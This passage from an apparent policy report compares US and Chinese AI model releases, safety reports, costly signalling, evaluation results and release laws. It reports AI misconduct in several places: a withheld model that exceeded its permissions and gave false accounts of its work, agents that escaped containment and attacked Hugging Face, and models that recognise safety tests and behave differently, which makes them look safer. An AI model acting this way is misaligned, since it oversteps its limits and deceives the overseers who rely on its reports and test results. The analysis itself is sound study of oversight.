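
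## How the releases compare and what a safety statement tells an outsider

Until someone makes a matched comparison of this kind, individual releases are the best evidence of how developers differ and why. The table lists twelve releases by date. The last column gives the developer's (or government's) reason for its choice of access, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, where it gives the reason for the late or missing report.

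| Model | Access | Who decided | First safety results | Risk named | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Staged, ending in open weights | OpenAI | During the stages | Fake news, abuse, spam | Time to look for harm |
| PanGu-α (2021) | Open weights for the smaller versions | Team led by a public laboratory | None | None | Largest version too big and laborious to test |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Open weights | DeepSeek | 8 months after release | Harmful answers | Help for researchers |
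| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Hosted | Google | 22 days after release | Severe risks, including hacking | Model was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Hosted | OpenAI | No report planned | None | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Hosted | xAI | 6 weeks after release | Weapons, hacking, deception | – |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Open weights | OpenAI | At release | Biology, hacking | Modified copies stayed below "high" |
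| Mythos Preview (2026) | Restricted | Anthropic | At announcement | Hacking | Head start for defenders |
| Fable 5 (2026) | Hosted, off for 18 days | Anthropic, then the US government | At release | Hacking, biology, chemistry | Foreign military intelligence |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Hosted, then open weights | Z.ai | Hacking scores only | Hacking | Time for safety tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Withheld | OpenAI | None | Exceeding permissions, false reports | Below OpenAI's standard |
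| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Hosted, then open weights | Moonshot | Hacking score at launch | Hacking | Not extending the frontier of hacking |

The developer alone decided on access in all but two cases. A government order took Fable 5 offline. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) confirms that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners at the government's request, then opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. PanGu-α is the only state-linked release in the table, but the strongest government intervention was against a private American company.

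All four Chinese releases included open weights, and their developers are known to have published results for only one severe risk, hacking. Most of the American models were hosted. But the American developers also had the strongest models and earned money by selling access to them, so the table alone is not enough to separate the effects of country, business model and capability.

GLM-5.3 scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks. Capability therefore cannot explain the whole difference in how they were released. The comparison is limited, though, because circumstances had also changed. By August, stronger models were on general sale behind filters.

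### Changes of practice at Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, and its papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3 included results of safety tests. It released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, its first model in a year, but did not release the weights, as *Life After Llama* describes. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and presents the evidence behind the decision to launch.

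Meta then returned to open weights but kept some models closed. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons.

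Meta's earlier safety results for the hosted Muse Spark 1.1 do not fully carry over to the downloadable Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates the hosted model "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them, but filters on Meta's servers cannot protect a downloaded copy. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said it passed release criteria based on the company's safety framework. The most useful evidence would be a test of deliberately modified copies, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

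Alibaba has been inconsistent about whether to open its models. It kept Qwen-3.7 closed, then announced on 19 July 2026 that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian think tank. Two days earlier, President Xi Jinping had endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

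OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. After GPT-2, it offered its main language models only as hosted services until it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Even then, it kept stronger models such as o3 closed.

All three companies now publish the weights of some models but keep their best models closed. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, by contrast, publish the weights of their leading models. "Open developer" and "closed developer" are poor labels because a company's policy can differ from one model to the next.

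### Why developers choose differently

Commercial interests explain much of the choice between open and hosted models. A company with the best model can charge for access, while a challenger can release free weights to attract developers who would otherwise build on a rival's product. Open weights also suit companies under American export controls. They let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes. About 70 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

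Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers had several strategies for earning money from open weights, but that the long-term viability of these strategies was uncertain. It also judged that government support had played a substantial role and might not last. Xi's speech does not settle whether it will, because he also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

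Meta's return to open weights also had a competitive side. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer that argued for American open models and criticised American restrictions that he said helped foreign laboratories.

Commercial interests explain less about safety reports, because a company can sell a hosted model with or without one. Meta published a longer report at about the same time as it moved to a closed model, built by a new AI laboratory and strong enough to reach Meta's "high risk" level. Any of these changes could have prompted the longer report.

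Regulation may account for part of the gap between the two countries. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports SemiAnalysis's argument that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on a model's capabilities. But American companies disclosed serious incidents with their agents in 2026 despite weak legal oversight, as Colville notes, so something other than law must have prompted the disclosures.

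Concern for reputation is one plausible reason for a developer to publish safety documentation. Critics had already attacked SpaceXAI over Grok's missing documentation when it released Grok 4.6 without a model card in August. It had published one by 10 September, when *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) described it as the first extensive card for any Grok model. The timing is consistent with criticism having prompted the card but does not prove that it did.

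In The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Clement Neo, co-founder of the Singapore testing company Neo Research, says he thinks Chinese companies invest less in frontier safety because they have concentrated on capability benchmarks, while companies such as Anthropic invested heavily in alignment research. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said at the 2024 Seoul AI summit that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed preparation, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. That article covers a 2025 Concordia AI report, which found that of 13 leading Chinese companies, nine had published technical reports and only three had given specific safety results. None had published results on weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

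Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. This could explain why Chinese companies support safety in principle but spend little on the risks that most worry American laboratories. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to set up safety teams and simulate attacks on their models, according to ZDNet Korea. Signing a pledge takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a company intends to keep it.

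### Costly signals

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that exposes the sender to political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down or fails to deliver. Such a signal is informative when a developer that did not mean it would have too much to lose by sending it.

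Suppose half of all developers are careful. If 90 percent of careful developers and 80 percent of careless ones would publish a general assurance of safety, then publishing one raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50 percent to only 53. Suppose also that 90 percent of careful developers but only 20 percent of careless ones would take a more expensive step. A developer that takes that step has an 82 percent chance of being careful.

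CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost. The examples in the last column apply its categories to the developers in this comparison.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | A safety framework |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Staff time for a long system card |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing access for outside evaluators |
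| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn some back | Z.ai's planned spending on interpretability |

The CSET report's case study on language models includes Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. The researchers saw this as a costly signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid a careless race, because it could not recover what it lost by waiting. One of them, Helen Toner, was then on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Some critics doubt that the delay slowed anyone, since people at OpenAI may have known what Claude could do. Even if the delay had no effect on competitors, it could still show what Anthropic intended.

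The length of a safety report is fairly easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for, and raises the problem that incentives can change a signal's meaning over time. Once long reports win praise, a developer has a reason to write one for the praise. A developer has the most reason to leave out unfavourable results that outsiders could not otherwise have discovered, so including them is harder to fake. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how risky early versions of Mythos Preview were when staff began using them, and that admission is a better signal than another hundred pages of good scores.

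Length can make a report harder to check. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words and found few clean comparisons between models, because developers often chose different tests or ran the same test differently. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four American developers. Samadi considers a report strong if a reader can trace the steps from a measured ability to a danger level, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. The Muse Spark report does this better than many because it separates what the model could do before safeguards from the risk that remained in Meta's own product, though a reader still has to know how well Meta tested those safeguards.

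False statements are riskier for a company when someone might expose them, but outside evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. In November 2026, the research group METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks there. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The redactions may well have been justified, but they left outsiders unable to judge how convincing the data were.

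How much a delay shows about a developer's concern for safety depends on what the developer gives up while it waits. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own coding products during the two weeks before it published the weights, so it lost little and may have gained customers who could not yet run the model elsewhere. A careless company could have done the same. A longer delay, or one that depended on published test results, would have been harder for such a company to imitate.

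**A lost sale** is usually the strongest of the three signals, but only if the developer could have sold the product. Mythos Preview was very good at programming, and many companies would have paid for it. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions and gave users false accounts of its work. These are also defects in a commercial product, so OpenAI might have withheld it to protect its business even if it cared little about wider harm. Fable 5's shutdown isn't evidence of Anthropic's intentions because the company had no choice. A shortage of chips can also keep a model off the market, and outsiders may not be able to tell this from caution.

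CSET warns that companies may judge burdens differently from governments or from firms in other countries. A two-week delay that looks trivial to an American official could be a significant concession for a Chinese company whose business depends on releasing weights quickly.

### Warnings as advertising

A developer that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. Critics raised this objection to the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, and it also applies to warnings about AI in general. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, *China Daily* dismissed the proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

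The theory of costly signals supports part of the criticism. If a warning attracts customers and investors, a company with no interest in safety might issue it too. But a warning can benefit the company and still be true. The British government's tests, for example, confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

The advertising value of a warning also depends on which danger it describes. A model that can break into software is probably good at writing software, so a warning about that skill also promotes the model. Customers don't want a model that lies about whether it has finished a job, so admissions of deception or unauthorised actions are more believable than claims of dangerous skill, unless the developer uses them mainly to show how carefully it looks for faults.

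Warnings have also become riskier for the companies that issue them. OpenAI faced mostly ridicule for its warnings in 2019, whereas Anthropic publicised the hacking ability of this class of model and the government later forced it to switch off Fable 5.

### Checking words against tests

Outsiders can avoid some of this guesswork by testing the models. Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform that compares models from 15 leading developers on hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It measures what the models can do and how safely they behave, and tracks a risk index for each area. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025.

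Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model had risen by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for hacking and 17 percent for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. They were also the only families that always scored above 80 on a test of resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak. On this evidence, the two companies' extensive safety reporting reflected how their models behaved. Concordia AI is Chinese, so national loyalty is unlikely to explain the result.

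Among the other developers, a lack of published safety results did not reliably indicate riskier models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax published few such results, but the risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models for hacking, biology and chemistry peaked early and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology, and the American Grok models became much riskier in loss of control. Open-weight and closed models had similar safety levels overall, but open models had notably lower safety scores on biological risks. These scores do not show how an open model would behave after someone removed its refusals.

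Many developers in both countries had weak safeguards. Only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful requests in one biology test, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, so their overall risk was higher.

Later results show why a single safety rating can mislead. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its platform in July, so changes in method may explain some of the increase.

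Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions in a public test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 model releases, reduces this problem by keeping its questions private. In November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

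Keeping test questions private does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. Neo Research placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, then measured how often they recognised the test and changed their behaviour. The Next Web reports rates of nearly 80 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, 60 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was fictional but did not consistently act on this. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to weaker reasoning. Intelligibberish reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had tested before.

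Test results can distort a comparison when one model recognises tests more often than another. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10 percent of real situations but never when they recognise a test. If one recognises 80 percent of tests and the other 17 percent, the first will misbehave in 2 percent of tests and the second in 8.3 percent. The first looks about four times safer, although the two are equally dangerous. Real models don't behave this uniformly, but the error is worrying because stronger models tend to recognise tests more often, which would make them look safer than they are.

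The problem affects some tests more than others. Testing whether a model gives a usable recipe for a weapon after a jailbreak provides fairly direct evidence about its safeguards. Tests of honesty or obedience are more vulnerable, because they are meant to predict what a model will do when nothing indicates that it is being checked. These tests also matter most for faults like those OpenAI reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. Records of real use would be better evidence, but the developer controls them for a hosted model, and no one has a complete set for a downloaded model.

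## What governments require when a model is released

Governments receive some evidence that the public does not. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China all require documents from developers around a release, but they ask about different risks and make different parts of the documents public. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the testing arrangement in President Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. A December 2025 executive order targeted state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that generally only Congress can override them.

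### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a model can be very large and still fall below the threshold.

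*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law as reproduced by the online archive AGORA, requires every such developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day of release. The basic report contains little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

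The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The law therefore does not require developers to tell the public about bias or how often their models make things up.

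Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. They may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. California exempts both kinds of report from its public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymized account of the incidents each year.

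A model counts as released when its developer "deploys" it, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify or copy. This covers open weights and hosted access. It also covers a restricted release, unless the recipients get the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic therefore probably owed the public a report on Claude Mythos Preview, because its partners used the model to secure their own software. OpenAI owed no report on GPT-6.1 Astra because it never released the model.

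Two explanations that developers gave in 2025 would be weaker under SB 53. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but the law makes no exception for experimental models. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, which would now depend on how much computation went into it. Developers still have some discretion over updates, which need a new report only if they "substantially" modify the model. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it judges this. The fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no report breaks the law but does not risk these fines.

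### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's law, including its definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The comparison below uses the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

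| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Risk results published by release day | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
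| Company registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois's clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own. It therefore seems to apply from January 2027, although it refers to assessments under a framework that becomes mandatory a year later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) puts the start of many substantive duties in 2028.

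Registration could help outsiders identify state-linked developers. In both New York and Illinois, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded one must name only those who own 50 percent or more. Both states will publish a list of registered developers, but their laws do not specify whether the lists will include the owners. A laboratory that belongs to a government could argue that it does not have to register, because the two laws apply to "persons", which they define as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

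The largest difference is that only Illinois requires audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must know the technical field, have no financial interest in the developer, and see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

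The audit partly addresses the complaint that outsiders have to take a developer's word for its safety results. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including its own framework, not whether the model was safe enough to release, so a developer that promised little in its framework could pass easily.

### Disputes over compliance

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public accusation under SB 53. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI published a safety report on time, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking its own commitments. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI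 did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and its own experts suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, although OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this. It also acknowledged that its framework was ambiguously worded. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The case shows that a law enforcing a company's own rules is harder to apply when the company writes them vaguely.

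On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored models during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests, but it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

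In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and no court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

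An attack like this one may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but this counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model could therefore break into another company's systems without creating a duty to report it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

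Neither dispute is about a late or missing report. Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI released in August 2026 without a model card, is a more obvious candidate for such a case. The missing card does not prove a violation, because the law allows the required information to appear in any clearly published document and applies only to models above the computing threshold.

Developers can also comply with the rule on framework changes and still leave readers confused about what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of safety frameworks and checked whether a reader could learn of each material change from the developer's own account of the revision. The accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of the changes, and did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more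 likely to leave these out than changes that strengthened one.

A language model did most of the initial coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, so the exact percentages depend on one researcher's judgement. His legal point holds regardless of them. California requires developers to explain why they revised a framework, but not to list the changes. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies that show every edit to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

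### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Every developer must also publish a summary of the data it used for training. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk.

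Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. The Code lists four severe risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer must divide each risk into levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models might reach it. The developer has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

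Much of this information stays with the AI Office. Developers that sign the Code send the office their safety framework, every update to it, and a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An American company's long public system card is therefore more than the Code usually requires, and a company that publishes only a short summary may still have given the office a detailed report.

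OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU AI Act if they offer their models in the EU.

Under the EU's 2024 timetable, the Commission can fine these developers from August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three American states.

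### China's registration, tests and export rules

China checks some services before the public can use them, which none of the three American laws requires. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. The company must show that the service upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is sufficiently transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into tests and technical requirements for 31 kinds of risk. The standard is officially a recommendation, but it gives companies specific criteria for the mandatory assessment.

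The Interim Measures do not require the company to publish the results. They also don't require it to test whether the model could help with biological weapons or whether people could lose control of it. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan said that regulation of the most advanced models does not require regular simulated attacks and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

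Chinese authorities have discussed these dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force. A national standards committee and a government cybersecurity centre issued it in September 2024 and updated it a year later. It covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and misuse of open-source models. It grades risk by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent the system is, but no level of ability triggers a binding duty to test a model or hold it back. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that regulators make catastrophic-risk tests and company safety frameworks mandatory.

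CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that invites companies to register for safety assessments, tests for some dangerous abilities. In July 2025, it released results for 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a complete attack program from the models. CAICT placed one model in its safest category and rated three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

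CAICT names the companies it tested but reports most results without naming the model. For example, the institute wrote that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had produced 200 percent more harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it. Regulators and the industry can learn about a problem from such a result, but customers cannot use it to choose a safer model.

The results are also easy to overlook, even for specialists, so a search of company websites can miss them too. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding, who follows CAICT's work, observed that its testing seemed to have narrowed. The first round, in April 2024, tested for traits such as a desire for power, while a 2025 update covered only how often models made things up. He later wrote that he had been wrong because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models.

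On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. The American order against Claude Fable 5 had treated such remote use as an export. The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

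The exemption applies once a developer's weights are public, but the simplified licence suggests that the developer might need permission to publish them. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If China applies the controls to new open-weight models, officials could gain a say in release decisions that companies have so far mostly made themselves.

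### The same model from San Francisco and Beijing

Suppose two companies release equally powerful models in February 2027. One is in San Francisco and offers hosted access. The other is in Beijing, publishes the weights and runs a public chatbot in China. Each model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Each company earned more than $500 million in the previous year and offers its model in Europe.

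| Owed to | Hosted access from San Francisco | Open weights from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Framework and catastrophic-risk results under state law; summary of training data under EU law | Summary of training data under EU law; the American documents too, if state law reaches the company |
| American states | Registration in New York and Illinois, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | The same, if state law reaches the company |
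| EU AI Office | Notification, risk assessment, reports of serious incidents | The same |
| Chinese authorities | Nothing, unless it offers a service in China | Registration and security assessment for the chatbot; possibly registration or a licence for the export |

The American laws might apply to the Beijing company. SB 53 does not limit its duties to developers in California. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which seems to include a downloaded copy on a server in Manhattan. But an American attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets. If the company earned less than $500 million, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but its transparency report would need only basic details, not the results of risk assessments.

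A developer's duties in China would be less clear if it published a model's weights but ran no chatbot, because the Interim Measures are aimed at services for the public. A Chinese business that built a public chatbot on those weights could have to register instead.

After the release, the San Francisco company can monitor its users and may notice an incident itself, but the Beijing company cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. The American reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so the Beijing company could meet every deadline and still report very little.

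One of the two companies might publish a long system card on its website and the other only a few benchmark scores, even though both models passed tests before release. The law would explain part of this difference, because California requires developers to publish what they found about catastrophic risks, while China requires them to satisfy a regulator about content. DeepSeek has reportedly gone beyond the Chinese requirements by testing its models for self-replication and hacking, but it did not publish the results, according to Zhang and colleagues.

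SemiAnalysis found that 813 of 857 Chinese releases came with no safety disclosure. But many of those models ran in public services that had to pass a security assessment, so their developers had probably tested them for forbidden or discriminatory content. The law gives no comparable reason to think that anyone had tested them for help with biological weapons or for loss of control.

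## Safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but some of these frameworks have requirements that depend on how careful other developers are. A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. Suppose company A promises strong filters on any model that can automate cyberattacks, and company B then releases an equally capable model with no filters. A's model is as dangerous as before, but the clause may allow A to weaken its filters without breaking its promise.

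By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered how much risk their models add to the risk that competitors' models already create. This added risk is usually called marginal risk, as opposed to absolute risk, which is the total.

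### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause about competitors to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. If another company develops or releases a system with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability. A "high" capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a "critical" one could open a route with no precedent.

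Before relaxing its safeguards in response to another company's actions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what that company has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other company's, and share information to support that claim. An internal safety group advises on safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

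Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's clause on rivals could lead to that, but Fortune's summary omits most of the conditions. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release a high-risk system, while the framework also covers rivals that develop one.

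The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is easy to meet if the rival publishes weights. A downloaded copy of a model like GLM-5.3 has no filters unless someone adds them, so almost any filter on a hosted model would be enough.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy also allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

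Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by July in version 3.4, instead sets out what the company will do in three situations:

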